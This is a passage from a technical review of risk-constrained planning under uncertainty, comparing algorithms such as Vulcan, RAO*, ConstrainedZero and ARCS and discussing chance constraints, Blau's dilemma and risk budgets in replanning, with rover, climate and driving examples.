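Randomising greatly increased the expected payoff in these mazes. With a limit of 41% in the larger POMDP maze, the randomised plan had an expected payoff of 1,167, compared with 645 for a deterministic one. With a limit of 30% in a smaller maze, the randomised plan's payoff was 696 and the deterministic plan's was 107. For the rover with its sensor on, randomising raised the value by only 1%.

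### Vulcan: a separate test for every history

Ayton and Williams avoid the coupling between branches by testing each possible history separately. Suppose that a history consists of n actions with immediate risks r₁ to rₙ. The probability of surviving all of them is

S = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

and the sequence execution risk is (1 − S) / S if the agent survives. If it fails, the sequence execution risk is zero. For a fixed risk budget Δ, the condition is that

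(1 − S) / S ≤ Δ for every history that the plan allows

This is enough to keep the plan within its budget, because the average sequence execution risk over all histories equals the plan's execution risk. If every history is at or below Δ, so is the average. Failed histories count as zero, and dividing by S makes up for this. For example, a single action with a 2% risk leaves a surviving history with probability 98% and a sequence execution risk of 2/98, so the average is 98% × 2/98 = 2%.

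The planner can now check a history without knowing the rest of the plan, so it can again choose the best action in each situation separately. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it rules out some plans that fit the budget.

Vulcan's test would rule out the best plan on the slope. Vulcan assumes that the agent can see the state, and the rover cannot see what kind of ground it is on. But the rover knows whether it has tipped over, so the planner can treat the rover's belief about the ground as a visible state. After "firm", a fast crossing has a sequence execution risk of 0.743%, which is within the 1% budget. After "loose", even a slow crossing has a risk of 1.06%, just over the budget, so the rover would have to stop. The resulting plan would be worth 8.2 instead of 9.28 and would leave 0.395 percentage points of the budget unused.

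The planner loses this value because every history has the same limit. It can still move risk between steps within a history, but it cannot take less risk after "firm" in order to take more after "loose". Vulcan is faster because it gives up much of this division of risk across observations.

The designer can let the permitted risk grow with the expected reward, so that histories with a higher expected reward have higher risk limits. Ayton and Williams recommend averaging the reward over the outcomes of each action, because otherwise a single unlikely outcome with a low reward could rule out an action that is good overall.

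Vulcan applies the condition during Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of possible actions and outcomes by sampling. The search favours actions that have earned high rewards in earlier samples or that it has rarely tried. When a sampled history fails the condition, Vulcan deletes the last action and tries another. If no actions are left at a point in the tree, it deletes the action that led there. When time runs out, it also checks any of the plan's immediate outcomes that it has not yet sampled.

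### How fast Vulcan is

The first test was a game with three gambling machines. The player does not know how often each machine pays its higher reward, and updates a belief about this after every play. Each play also has a known 0.05% to 0.15% risk of ending the game. Ayton and Williams compared the plan Vulcan converges to with the best deterministic plan, for games of two to eight plays. The loss in reward was at most 3.3%. In four-play games with a range of risk limits, the loss averaged 4.45% across the cases that had any loss.

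An exhaustive version of Vulcan was about 600 times as fast as an exact method for games of six plays, and more than 50 times as fast as a method that allowed randomised plans and merged identical states. With nine plays, the exhaustive version took 18 minutes, while the sampling version found the same plan in 90% of its one-minute runs.

RAO\* was about twice as fast as Vulcan in games of up to seven plays. It could use good estimates, because the expected reward is at most 0.7 per play, even from the best machine, and the risk of the next play is a simple underestimate of the total risk. With nine plays, Vulcan was twice as fast. With ten plays and a risk limit of 1.25%, RAO\* took 3,516 seconds to find the best plan. Vulcan always returned a complete plan when it had at least 310 seconds, and its plans earned on average 1.2% less than the best one.

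In shorter runs, some plans had no action for certain outcomes. Their expected rewards also tended to be too high, because the search had not yet found the unlikely histories that broke the condition. If Vulcan stops before its plan is complete, the risk limit covers only the part it has explored. Its early results can therefore be too optimistic, like those of RAO\*.

In the second test, a vehicle explores an area with obstacles and collects samples. It makes nine moves, with eight possible directions and four possible sample values each time, which gives about 3.5 × 10¹³ histories. A plan chooses only one direction in each situation, so it has to cover about 262,000 of these histories. Vulcan took three minutes to find a plan, in which the vehicle passed through a narrow gap between obstacles when its samples were valuable enough to justify the risk.

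### Testing beliefs instead of plans

Zhitnikov and Indelman criticise RAO\*'s pruning test because it is necessary but not sufficient. Every plan within the budget passes, but so do some plans that exceed it. Suppose the rover, with its sensor off, must drive down a ramp with a 0.8% risk of falling off and then cross the slope. A test of the immediate risk alone would keep the ramp, because 0.8% is below the 1% budget. But even a slow crossing brings the total to 1.09%. The planner detects this only after working out the crossing and rechecking the total.

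The second check means that a finished search still respects the budget, so the weakness costs time rather than safety. Zhitnikov and Indelman want a constraint that the planner can settle on its way down the tree. They require that

Pr(every future belief gives at least a probability δ of being safe) ≥ 1 − ε

where the outer probability covers the observations that the agent may make. The designer chooses both δ and ε.

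If ε is zero, the planner can reject an action and stop sampling observations for it as soon as it finds one belief below δ. Every action that remains satisfies the constraint for the observations sampled. If ε is larger, the planner counts how many sampled sequences of observations pass and how many fail. With 100 sequences and an ε of 10%, it can accept a plan after 90 pass and reject it after 11 fail.

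On the slope, suppose δ is 99%, ε is zero and the rover makes no further observations once it starts to cross. A fast crossing after "firm" passes, with a 99.26% probability of being safe. A slow crossing after "loose" narrowly fails, at 98.95%, so the rover has to stop. Vulcan would choose the same plan.

A designer with a fixed risk budget for the whole task would still need a limit beyond the new constraint. If ε were 20%, the planner could ignore the "loose" branch, which has a probability of only 18%. The rover could then cross fast after either reading, at a total risk of 2.45%. Risk can also build up over time. If each of ten steps carries a separate 1% chance of failure, every belief may satisfy the constraint while the agent's total risk approaches 10%.

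The constraint also works badly when failures are obvious. If the rover could detect that it had tipped over, one of its possible future beliefs would assign zero probability to being safe. With an ε of zero, the planner would have to forbid every crossing, unless its samples missed that observation.

Zhitnikov and Indelman compared the belief constraint with a chance constraint in simulations of a robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Each setting had 50 runs, and the robot replanned after every move. When it looked only one step ahead, it collided in 2 to 7 runs with the belief constraint and in 19 to 39 with the chance constraint. But the chance constraint allowed a 10% to 30% risk in every new plan, so the collisions do not show that the planner broke its limit. The belief constraint was stricter at the same threshold, and the robot earned less reward with it in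 every setting. When the robot looked two steps ahead, the difference in collisions largely disappeared. At comparable thresholds, there were 5, 7 and 12 collisions with the belief constraint, and 7, 5 and 13 with a simplified chance constraint.

The belief constraint was much faster. The table shows planning times for two steps ahead and a threshold of 90%.

| Planner | Total planning time | Actions examined |
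| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief constraint | 360 s | 602,389 |
| Chance constraint, simplified | 445 s | 645,943 |
| Chance constraint, full | 1,899 s | 649,736 |

Most of the time saved probably comes from not having to keep the separate beliefs for reward and risk described earlier, as the full version does. The simplified version uses the same beliefs for both and saves almost as much time as the planner with the belief constraint. Better pruning contributes less, since the planner with the belief constraint examined only 7% fewer actions than the full version.

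### ConstrainedZero: learning to estimate risk

ConstrainedZero (Moss et al., 2024) replaces hand-made estimates with learned ones. It trains a neural network on simulated runs to predict, from a summary of the agent's belief, the reward still to come, which actions are promising and how likely the agent is to fail. To train the failure prediction, the planner labels each step of a run by whether the agent failed at that step or later. It alternates between searching with the current network and retraining it on the results.

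The network saves the planner from simulating every course of events to the end. At each belief in the search tree, the planner combines the immediate risk p with the network's estimate p′ of the risk that follows:

F = p + d × (1 − p) × p′

Here d is a discount on later failures. With d equal to 1, the formula looks like the execution-risk recursion, but Moss and colleagues derive it by assuming that failing now and failing later are independent. For the two fast crossings discussed earlier, its estimate is 4.84% instead of 4.50%. A smaller d lowers the estimate. At 0.5 it would be only 3.6%, so the planner could accept a plan that exceeds its budget. The planner also averages F over all its simulations, including those with later actions that the agent may never take.

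If a search considers only actions whose estimated risk is within the budget, a strict budget may leave it with no actions to choose from. For example, a rover that has to cross the slope with its sensor off and a budget of 0.2% would be stuck, because even a slow crossing has a risk of 0.29%. ConstrainedZero therefore keeps a separate risk threshold for each belief. It starts each threshold at the designer's limit and adjusts it during the search with adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method for keeping prediction intervals valid without assumptions about how the data arise.

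Adjusting the threshold allows the search to continue, but it turns the designer's budget from a strict limit into a target. If the threshold rises from 0.2% to 0.3%, the slow crossing passes even though it exceeds the budget. Even with a fixed threshold, the plan could exceed the budget, because the planner would be comparing the threshold with a learned estimate that might be wrong.

The evidence that ConstrainedZero is safe is therefore experimental. Moss and colleagues tested it on finding a robot's position, avoiding aircraft collisions and storing carbon dioxide safely, and they report that it can reach a target level of safety. These results support its use on problems that resemble the training simulations, but they do not bound the risk in a new problem.

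### What remains when time runs out

The exhaustive search in Guo and Wang's 2026 planner cannot miss a dangerous sequence of actions within its fixed depth, but with five actions and a depth of ten, it would have to check almost 10 million sequences.

An agent with little time to plan may need a guarantee from an unfinished search more than a better finished plan. RAMCP is the only method in the table below that gives an upper bound on total risk when it stops early.

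| Method | Kind of state | Result of a full search | Guarantee if stopped early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAO\* | Hidden, with a finite set of observations | Best deterministic plan within the budget | None, because the estimated risk may be too low |
| RAMCP | Hidden, but with observable rewards | Approaches the best randomised plan within the limit | Risk is at most the larger of the limit and the current upper bound |
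| Vulcan | Observable | Deterministic plan within the budget, a few percent below the best in tests | The limit covers only the explored part of the plan |
| Belief constraint with ε = 0 | Hidden, including continuous states | Every sampled belief meets the safety threshold | Covers only first actions that the planner has fully examined |
| ConstrainedZero | Hidden, including continuous states | Plan based on learned estimates and an adjustable threshold | No strict limit on risk |

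## Whether the budget must hold on average or in every branch

After a "loose" reading, a planner that applies the 1% risk budget to the whole plan lets the rover cross slowly, while Vulcan makes it stop. The two planners read the budget differently. The first only requires it to hold on average over the branches, weighted by their probabilities, so a low-risk branch can pay for a high-risk one. If the budget has to hold in every branch, the conditional risk Δᵢ of each branch must satisfy

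Δᵢ ≤ Δ for every branch i

and no observation may leave the agent facing more than the limit. A plan that meets the every-branch rule also meets the average rule, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. The reverse does not hold. The rover's best plan fits the budget as a whole but slightly exceeds the limit after "loose", so the every-branch rule lowers its value from 9.28 to 8.2.

Operations researchers have distinguished the two rules since the 1960s. Charnes and Kirby (1965), in *Some Special P-Models in Chance-Constrained Programming*, call a constraint "total" if its probability covers everything that may happen, and "conditional" if the planner recalculates the probability given what it observed in earlier periods. They also let a conditional limit depend on those observations, so a planner could allow a risk of 0.8% after "firm" and 1.1% after "loose". These limits would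 permit the rover's best plan and keep the total risk at or below 0.854%.

### A rover in a cave

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, by Ho, Becker and colleagues, gives an example of a plan that meets the budget on average but goes well over it in one branch. A rover must drive through one of two tunnels, and its expected total cost must not exceed 5. Tunnel A offers the higher reward, but it is equally likely to be rocky or clear, and rocks cause damage with a cost of 10. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time, so tunnel A has an expected cost of 8 after the observation "rocky" and 2 after "clear". The two observations are equally likely, so always taking tunnel A has an expected cost of exactly 5, which the average rule allows.

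In the simplified version that Ho and colleagues calculate, tunnel B has a cost too. A rover that heads for tunnel A and enters it whatever it observes earns 12 on average, at an expected cost of 5. A rover that chooses tunnel B at the start earns 10 at the same expected cost. The best plan under the average rule is therefore always to enter tunnel A. In half of all runs, the rover observes rocks and enters anyway, at an expected cost of 8, although it could still turn to tunnel B and stay within the limit.

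Ho and colleagues call this behaviour stochastic self-destruction. They attribute it to how the problem is posed rather than to any algorithm, so a better solver would find the same plan. Banning random choices would not prevent it either, because the plan in the cave is already deterministic.

If the rover replans after observing rocks, with the limit still at 5, entering tunnel A would exceed the limit, so it turns to tunnel B instead. But heading to tunnel A was worthwhile only because the rover planned to enter it after either observation. In simulations, a planner that recalculated at every step earned 6.12 on average, roughly half the original plan's expected return and well below the 10 it could have earned from tunnel B.

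### A limit on every history

To remove the reversal, Ho and colleagues apply the limit again at every point the agent may reach. Without discounting, their constraint is

W(h) + V(h) ≤ ĉ for every history h that the plan may produce

where W(h) is the expected cost of the actions taken so far, V(h) is the expected cost of the rest of the plan and ĉ is the limit. The planner can treat the difference between ĉ and W(h) as an allowance that shrinks with each action:

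new allowance = old allowance − expected cost of the action

Heading for tunnel A uses none of the budget, so the rover still has an allowance of 5 when it observes rocks. Tunnel A would use 8, so the constraint rules it out, and the best remaining plan is to choose tunnel B at the start. On the slope, where failure counts as 1, the rover's allowance after reading the sensor is 1%. If it first had to take the ramp's 0.2% risk, the allowance would be 0.8%.

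The planner calculates each cost from the agent's belief when it acted. A rover that hits a rock after observing "clear" has therefore had bad luck, but it has not broken the constraint. This rule is less strict than the one Haviv proposed in 1996 for agents that can see the state, which must hold in every possible course of events. Ho and colleagues consider Haviv's rule too conservative when the state is hidden, because the agent can rarely rule out every bad outcome.

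The recursive constraint also makes planning easier because it restores Bellman's principle of optimality, the principle that the remainder of a best plan is itself a best plan from the point the agent has reached. The principle fails under the average rule because all the branches share one limit. Under the recursive constraint, the planner needs only the current belief and the remaining allowance, which depends on the agent's own past and not on branches it did not enter. The planner can therefore work backwards from the end of the task, as in an ordinary POMDP.

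Under the average rule, the rover could use the rest of its budget by tossing a coin to choose between actions. Tossing a coin no longer helps under the recursive constraint, for a related reason. A history includes the action that the coin selected, so the constraint applies again after the toss. Every action the coin might select must therefore be permissible by itself, and the agent does at least as well by always taking the most rewarding one. Ho and colleagues prove that if any plan satisfies the constraint, some deterministic plan is optimal.

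### What the recursive constraint costs in practice

The ARCS algorithm starts from the plan with the lowest expected cost and improves it by sampling histories. For every belief in its tree, it keeps bounds on reward and cost and tracks how many more steps it can guarantee the constraint will hold. It stops when the guarantee covers the whole task and the plan's reward is within a chosen distance of the best possible. Any plan it returns therefore meets both conditions, but on some problems the algorithm may never stop.

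Ho and colleagues compared ARCS with CGCP, a planner that limits only the average cost, and with a version of CGCP that replans at every step. In the tiger problem, a standard test, the agent listens to find out which of two doors hides a tiger. In the rock-sampling problems, a rover on a grid decides which rocks to collect. Each cell in the table gives the share of runs that broke the recursive constraint, followed by the average reward.

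| Problem | CGCP | CGCP with replanning | ARCS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simplified cave | 51%, 12.00 | 0%, 6.12 | 0%, 10.00 |
| Tiger | 75%, −1.69 | 14%, −2.98 | 0%, −5.75 |
| Rock sampling, 4 × 4 grid | 51%, 10.43 | 78%, 1.68 | 0%, 6.52 |
| Rock sampling, 5 × 5 grid | 41%, 11.98 | 18%, 9.64 | 0%, 11.77 |
| Rock sampling, 7 × 7 grid | 36%, 10.78 | 20%, 11.17 | 0%, 6.61 |
| Larger cave with three tunnels | 50%, 1.61 | 31%, 1.22 | 0%, 1.03 |

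ARCS has zeros in the last column by design, because a violation here means breaking the constraint that ARCS enforces. CGCP's violation rates are more informative because they show that self-destruction is common on standard problems, not just in an example constructed to produce it. In the larger cave, CGCP drove through tunnel A 51% of the time even when it had observed rocks there. Replanning did not fix this, and it lowered the reward in five of the six problems.

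ARCS earned 2% less than CGCP on the 5 × 5 grid, but more than a third less on the other two grids and in the larger cave, so Ho and colleagues are generous in calling its rewards competitive. Some of the loss may come from slow searching. When the cost limit was too high to matter, ARCS matched the other planners on the 4 × 4 grid and in the larger cave, so its losses there probably come from the constraint. But on the 5 × 5 grid it reached only 15.3 after 1,000 seconds, compared with 24.0 for the others, so the low reward on the 7 × 7 grid could have either cause.

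### When information does harm

The every-branch rule has the opposite defect. It can leave an agent worse off with a free, accurate sensor than without one. Suppose the rover can only cross slowly or stop. With its sensor off, it crosses slowly at a risk of 0.29%, for a value of 6. With the sensor on, it can still cross after a reading of "firm", but after "loose" the risk of 1.05% exceeds the limit and it has to stop. The expected value falls to 0.82 × 6, or 4.92.

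Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, found the first example of this kind. Decision analysts value information by how much it raises the expected value of the best decision. In ordinary decision analysis this value is never negative, because the decision-maker can ignore what it learns. In Blau's chance-constrained example, a sample had negative value, and perfect information had an even lower value.

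On the slope, perfect information also lowers the plan's value, though by less than the sensor does. A rover that knew the ground would cross slowly when it was firm and stop when it was loose, for a value of 5.4. The loss arises when information is accurate enough to push one branch over the risk limit. A sensor that was right only 80% of the time would cause no loss, because after a "loose" reading the rover would put the probability of loose ground at 31%, and a slow crossing would then carry a risk of 0.68%, which the limit permits.

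When the rover can also cross fast, the sensor raises the value from 6 to 8.2 even under the every-branch rule, because the rover gains more by crossing fast after "firm" than it loses by stopping after "loose". Information is harmful only when the planner loses more after the observations that restrict its choices than it gains after the others.

Climate policy has the same structure. *Uncertainty & Learning in Global Climate Analysis* (Lorenz, 2011) includes a paper written with Schmidt, Held and Kriegler that treats a target such as 2°C as a limit on the probability of exceeding it. In the paper's example, climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4°C, and the permitted chance of exceeding the target is 50%. A government that learns nothing more can choose a policy that works for the two lower values, with a one in three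 chance of failure. A government that will learn the true value has to meet the target in all three cases. If the policies needed for the three values cost 1, 2 and 6, for example, the informed government pays 3 on average and the uninformed one pays 2.

Lorenz and colleagues construct a second example in which learning narrows the uncertainty without eliminating it, and the same loss appears. They anticipate the objection that perfect knowledge leaves no room for a 50% risk and so tightens the target unfairly.

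The every-branch rule can also become impossible to meet. If the rover could not stop because it had to leave the foot of the slope before nightfall, no permitted action would remain after "loose". Charnes and Kirby already considered it "quite likely" that a conditional constraint would be impossible to satisfy after some observations. *Admissible Decision Rules for the E-Model of Chance-Constrained Programming* (Eisner, Kaplan and Soden, 1971) examines in detail how earlier decisions and observations affect later constraints. The problem is serious for climate targets, because a government that learned that climate sensitivity was very high might find no policy that could still keep warming below 2°C.

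### The argument over Blau's dilemma

Charnes and Cooper, who had introduced chance-constrained programming, replied to Blau in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). They objected that Blau drew broad philosophical conclusions about Bayesian and classical statistics from the example without working out the connection. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981) discussed the dilemma as part of a wider attack on chance-constrained programming, and also found little evidence that people applied the method with the necessary care. According to Lorenz and colleagues, Charnes and Cooper's criticisms concerned details of these papers, and a later rigorous analysis confirmed the problem.

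That analysis comes from LaValle's *On information-augmented chance-constrained programs* (1986), which compares the best achievable values under different assumptions about what the decision-maker will learn. Whether information can hurt depends on where the constraint applies. If the limit covers only the average, which LaValle calls an "ex ante" constraint, information can never hurt, because the agent can ignore the signal and follow any plan that was permissible without it, at the same total risk. On the slope, the rover could cross slowly after both readings and still earn 6. However, the planner then faces stochastic self-destruction again.

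Jagannathan's *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985) instead combines the plan's cost and its probability of violating the constraint in a utility function, so that the value of information behaves normally. LaValle's *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"* (1987) objects that maximising such a utility is not equivalent to meeting the original constraint, so Jagannathan's result does not refute Blau's example. LaValle also argues that the utility function must be linear in one of its terms. Jagannathan's *Response* (1987) gives a counterexample and says that LaValle's argument for linearity relies on a wrongly stated result.

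The slope example shows why it matters whether the penalty is linear in risk. Suppose the planner subtracts a penalty proportional to the square of the risk, measured in percent. Crossing slowly with the sensor off carries a risk of 0.29%, which squares to 0.084. With the sensor on, the same slow crossing carries a risk of 0.12% after "firm" and 1.05% after "loose", and the average of the squares is 0.211. The penalty is two and a half times as large, although the rover does the same thing on the same ground. A penalty proportional to the risk would be the same in both cases. A fixed limit is an extreme case of a nonlinear penalty, with no penalty below 1% and a prohibitive one above it.

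*Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (Nau, 1987) reviews the exchange and uses one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming. LaValle's objection seems right on the main point, since a utility function avoids the dilemma by giving up the fixed limit. Lorenz and colleagues later looked for a nonlinear trade-off between cost and risk that would still be equivalent to maximising expected utility, but found no convincing one.

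The loss in Blau's dilemma is partly a result of how the calculation treats risk. When the rover stops after "loose", it gives up 1.08 in expected value, but its total risk also falls from 0.29% to 0.10%. The added safety does not offset the lost value, because a chance constraint treats all risks below the limit as equally acceptable. Whether the sensor did harm depends on how bad it is to lose a rover, and the limit was meant to make that judgment unnecessary.

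### Keeping to a plan

Decision theorists call an agent dynamically consistent if, when the time comes, it still wants to do what it planned. An agent with a chance constraint may not be. It can respond by binding itself to the first plan, by choosing afresh at each step under the same limit and ignoring the earlier plan, or by anticipating its later choices and planning around them.

| Approach | Simplified cave | Slope, slow or stop only | Slope, all actions |
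| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bind itself to the first plan | 12 | 6 | 9.28 |
| Anticipate later choices | 10 | 6, with the sensor off | 8.2 |
| Choose afresh | 6.12 in simulation | 4.92, if it turns the sensor on | 8.2 |

An agent that chooses afresh at each step never does better than one that anticipates its later choices. In the cave, the rover heads for tunnel A because it expects to enter it, but then doesn't. A rover that anticipated this would choose tunnel B from the start, which is also the best plan under the recursive constraint. That constraint makes an agent consistent, but information can still leave the agent worse off. On the slope with two actions, a rover that anticipated its own refusal to cross would leave the sensor off, and might even accept a lower reward to keep it off.

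Wakker proved in 1988 that the dilemma extends well beyond such examples. He showed that information can make an agent worse off if the agent anticipates its later decisions correctly, cares only about what can still happen (consequentialism), and has preferences that violate independence. Independence requires that an agent who prefers one gamble to another still prefers the first when the same third gamble is mixed into both. Lorenz and colleagues apply the theorem to chance constraints.

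Any chance constraint can violate independence. If the risk limit is 1% and the only choice is between a fast and a slow crossing after "firm", the fast one is better, because both are within the limit and it earns more. The preference reverses when both options also include the same 18% chance of a medium-speed crossing after "loose", which has a conditional risk of 4%. The total risk is then 1.325% with the fast crossing and 0.821% with the slow one, so only the slow one meets the limit.

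A designer who wants to keep the limit and avoid harmful information must therefore give up consequentialism, as binding does. When the rover crosses slowly after "loose", the justification is that the whole plan had a risk of 0.794%, even though the rover now knows that it is not in the safer branch. This is reasonable if the requirement concerns the whole task. A space agency that accepts the loss of one rover in a hundred has no reason to care that the losses are concentrated after one reading.

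The argument for the average rule is much less convincing when the bad branch is very bad. In the climate example, the cheapest plan under that rule is to meet the target if climate sensitivity turns out to be 2 or 3°C, and make no effort if it is 4°C. The overall probability of exceeding the target is then one in three, well within the 50% limit. Lorenz and colleagues find it questionable to give up on emission cuts after bad news only because there would have been no risk if the news had been good. The same objection applies to the rover that drives into rocks it has just observed.

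An agent can also commit to a risk allocation instead of a list of actions. If the rover stored a 1.1% limit for the "loose" branch before reading the sensor, it could replan freely within that limit and would still cross slowly. It would have to record that this branch has its own limit and treat that limit as fixed.

### Measures of risk that agree over time

Another approach is to change how the agent measures risk. A risk measure is time-consistent if, whenever it is certain to rate plan A no riskier than plan B tomorrow, it also rates A no riskier than B today. The probability of failure has this property, because today's probability is the average of the probabilities the agent could assign tomorrow. The reversals on the slope come from placing a fixed limit on that probability.

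Conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst share α of outcomes, does not have this property when a planner applies it once to the total cost of a task. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* uses it in this form, starting from the agent's current belief. One reason the paper gives for choosing it is that it is coherent, meaning that it satisfies four axioms, one of which is that the risk of two costs combined is never greater than the sum of their separate risks. None of the axioms concerns time. If α is one tenth, then after an observation the agent averages over the worst tenth of the outcomes that are still possible, and these may include outcomes that were not in the worst tenth at the start.

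A planner can make the measure time-consistent by nesting it. Working backwards from the end, the planner measures the risk after each observation and then applies the same measure to those results. For a task that can only succeed or fail, the measure is the probability of failure divided by α, as long as that probability is below α, so a 1% risk budget becomes a limit of 1%/α. The table applies this to the rover's plan of going fast after "firm" and slowly after "loose".

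| Share of worst outcomes, α | After "firm" | After "loose" | Nested risk at the start | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.74% | 1.05% | 0.794% | 1% |
| 50% | 1.48% | 2.10% | 1.70% | 2% |
| 10% | 7.4% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10% |

When α is 100%, the measure is an ordinary average and gives the average rule. When α is 10%, the "loose" reading alone makes up the worst tenth, so the limit applies to that branch and the rover has to stop. A designer can set α to get a rule between the two.

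Nesting prevents reversals when the agent minimises the measure, but not always when the agent has to keep it below a limit. With α at 50% and a limit of 2%, the plan passes at the start with a risk of 1.70%, but its risk after "loose" is 2.10%. A rover that replanned with the same limit would then stop, as it did under the average rule.

The nested figure also depends on what the agent will learn. With α at 10%, a slow crossing has a measured risk of 2.9% when the sensor is off, but 10.5% if the rover reads the sensor and crosses slowly anyway. Nesting therefore still has Blau's dilemma. It also makes the risk budget lose its plain meaning, because a mission manager can interpret a 1% chance of losing the rover, but not an average over the worst tenth of several averages over worst tenths.

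### Putting a price on failure

Maximising expected utility with an explicit cost of failure avoids both reversals and harmful information. Lorenz and colleagues propose a version called cost-risk analysis, in which the planner minimises

w × cost + probability of exceeding the target

The weight w is how many percentage points of extra risk the decision-maker would accept to save one unit of cost. Because the expression is linear in the probability, it satisfies independence, so Wakker's theorem no longer applies.

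If losing the rover counts as a loss of 500, the best plan with the sensor on is to go fast after "firm" and slowly after "loose". The rover would gain nothing by changing this plan after either reading, since a slow crossing after "loose" earns 6 and adds an expected loss of only 5.25. If losing the rover counts as a loss of 1,000 and it can only cross slowly or stop, it stops after "loose", as it did under the every-branch rule. But the sensor now helps, raising the value after expected losses from 3.1 (6 − 2.9) for crossing slowly without it to 3.91 (4.92 − 1.01).

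The price is hard to choose. Lorenz and colleagues concede that people struggle to value a probability in terms of cost, though they think it may still be easier than putting a monetary value on every kind of climate damage. They suggest counting damage to markets as an ordinary cost and using the risk term for losses that have no market price, such as deaths and forced migration.

In *A Decision Analytic Approach to Reliability-Based Design Optimization*, Bordley and Pollock (2008) suggest that engineers estimate how likely each level of performance is to achieve the project's overall goal, which may be easier than setting a price. The planner then maximises the probability that the goal is achieved and no constraint is violated. Suppose the rover's mission would achieve its goal with probability 95% if the rover stopped, 98% if it crossed slowly and 100% if it crossed fast, provided it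 survived. With the sensor off, a slow crossing succeeds with probability 97.7% and a fast one with 97.55%, so the rover goes slowly. With the sensor on, going fast after "firm" and slowly after "loose" raises the probability of success to 98.8%. The method never favours tossing a coin or makes information harmful, but a small error in the engineer's estimates could reverse its choice between the two speeds.

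Bordley and Pollock also give a legal reason for dropping a limit below which differences in risk don't count. They argue that under modern product liability law, a company could be held liable for an injury that a safer design would have prevented at negligible cost.

Penalizing risk and limiting it can still lead to much the same decisions. The University of Hamburg's *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (2026) reports that cost-risk analysis and the cheapest way of meeting a fixed target gave nearly equivalent outcomes in an updated model of the climate and the economy. The two approaches can lead to different decisions when the rewards change, because the same penalty may then lead the agent to accept a different level of risk.

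## Keeping account of risk while replanning

An agent that keeps to one plan has to divide its risk budget only once. Most robots plan a few steps ahead, carry out the first step and then plan again, as the cars described earlier did. Control engineers call this receding-horizon control. *Stochastic Neural Signed Swept Volume for Real-time Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) uses it for a jointed robot among moving obstacles, with a chance constraint on each short plan.

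Limiting the risk of each short plan doesn't limit the risk of the whole task, because the robot never carries out most of what it plans. The planner also needs a running record of how much of the risk budget is left.

### Spending the same share at every step

Suppose a task has T steps and a risk budget of Δ, and the planner looks N steps ahead. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, by Huang and colleagues, shows that giving each plan its proportional share, ΔN/T, can exceed the budget. The planner can put the whole share on the first step each time it replans, and over T steps these risks add up to ΔN, which is N times the budget.

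For example, suppose a rover has to drive 100 legs with at most a 1% chance of failure. On each leg it can take a shortcut with a 0.1% chance of failure or a detour with none. Its planner looks ten legs ahead, so each plan gets a tenth of the budget, 0.1%, which is enough for one shortcut. If saving time early is worth slightly more than saving it later, the planner chooses a shortcut now and nine detours afterwards. After the rover takes the shortcut, the planner looks at the next ten legs, allots another 0.1% and makes the same choice. The rover therefore never takes the planned detours. It takes 100 shortcuts, with risks that add up to 10%, and its true chance of failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

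Huang and colleagues show how replanning can break a risk limit, using the example of a racing driver who faces two sharp curves and a 10% limit on the chance of crashing. Taking either curve fast carries a 10% risk, and taking it slowly carries none. The planner first chooses to take the first curve fast and the second slowly. If the driver survives the first curve, the planner applies the 10% limit again and chooses to take the second one fast too, so the total risk is 10% + 0.9 × 10%, or 19%.

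A planner could avoid this by limiting the risk of each step to Δ/T. But on the 100-leg drive that limit would be 0.01% per leg, so the rover could never take a shortcut.

### A balance that runs down

Huang and colleagues let the designer set an interval risk bound, a limit that may grow with the length of the drive:

Pr(collision within T steps) ≤ ρ₀ + δT

Here ρ₀ is a fixed amount and δ an allowance per step. For a single task with a fixed risk budget, the designer sets δ to zero. To limit the rate of collisions over a long period, the designer sets ρ₀ to zero instead. Their algorithm, risk-budget receding-horizon control, keeps a balance ρ:

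1. Set ρ to ρ₀.
2. Look for the cheapest plan for the next N steps with a total risk of at most ρ. For every step, count the chance of a collision at that step and the chance of a collision during an emergency stop that begins there.
3. If there is such a plan, subtract from ρ the risk of its first action and the risk of an emergency stop right after it. Then carry out the action.
4. If there is no such plan, brake as hard as possible, or stay put if the vehicle has already stopped. Subtract nothing.
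5. Update the belief with the new observation, add δ to ρ and return to line 2.

Stopping the vehicle in line 4 never exceeds the risk budget, because the planner already deducted the risk of that stop in line 3 of an earlier round. This relies on counting a stationary vehicle as safe, even if another vehicle then drives into it.

The planner calculates the risk of the first action and the stop after it by assuming that the vehicle will observe nothing new in the meantime. For later steps, it can use a more optimistic assumption, such as that the vehicle will make the most likely observations. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the planner rechecks each later step before the vehicle takes it.

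On the 100-leg drive, suppose that an emergency stop after a shortcut carries a 0.025% risk and that detours carry none. Each shortcut then uses 0.125 percentage points of the risk budget. With ρ₀ at 1% and no allowance, the rover has enough risk budget for eight shortcuts. It takes them on the first eight legs, even if later ones would save more time, because those later legs are beyond its planning horizon. With ρ₀ at zero and an allowance of 0.01% per leg, it must accumulate allowance before it can take a shortcut. It takes its first on the 14th leg and seven in all.

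The proof works backwards from the end of the drive. Suppose the planner has found a plan and the balance is ρ. A collision can then happen in one of three ways:

- during the first action, with probability g
- during an emergency stop, if the planner finds no plan at the next step, with probability at most s
- after the planner next finds a plan, with probability at most ρ − g − s plus the allowances still to come

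The third limit is the bound already proved for later steps, and it does not depend on what the vehicle observes. The three limits add up to ρ plus the remaining allowances. At the start of the drive, this sum is ρ₀ + δT, provided that the planner can find a first plan.

### Tests on simulated roads and a truck

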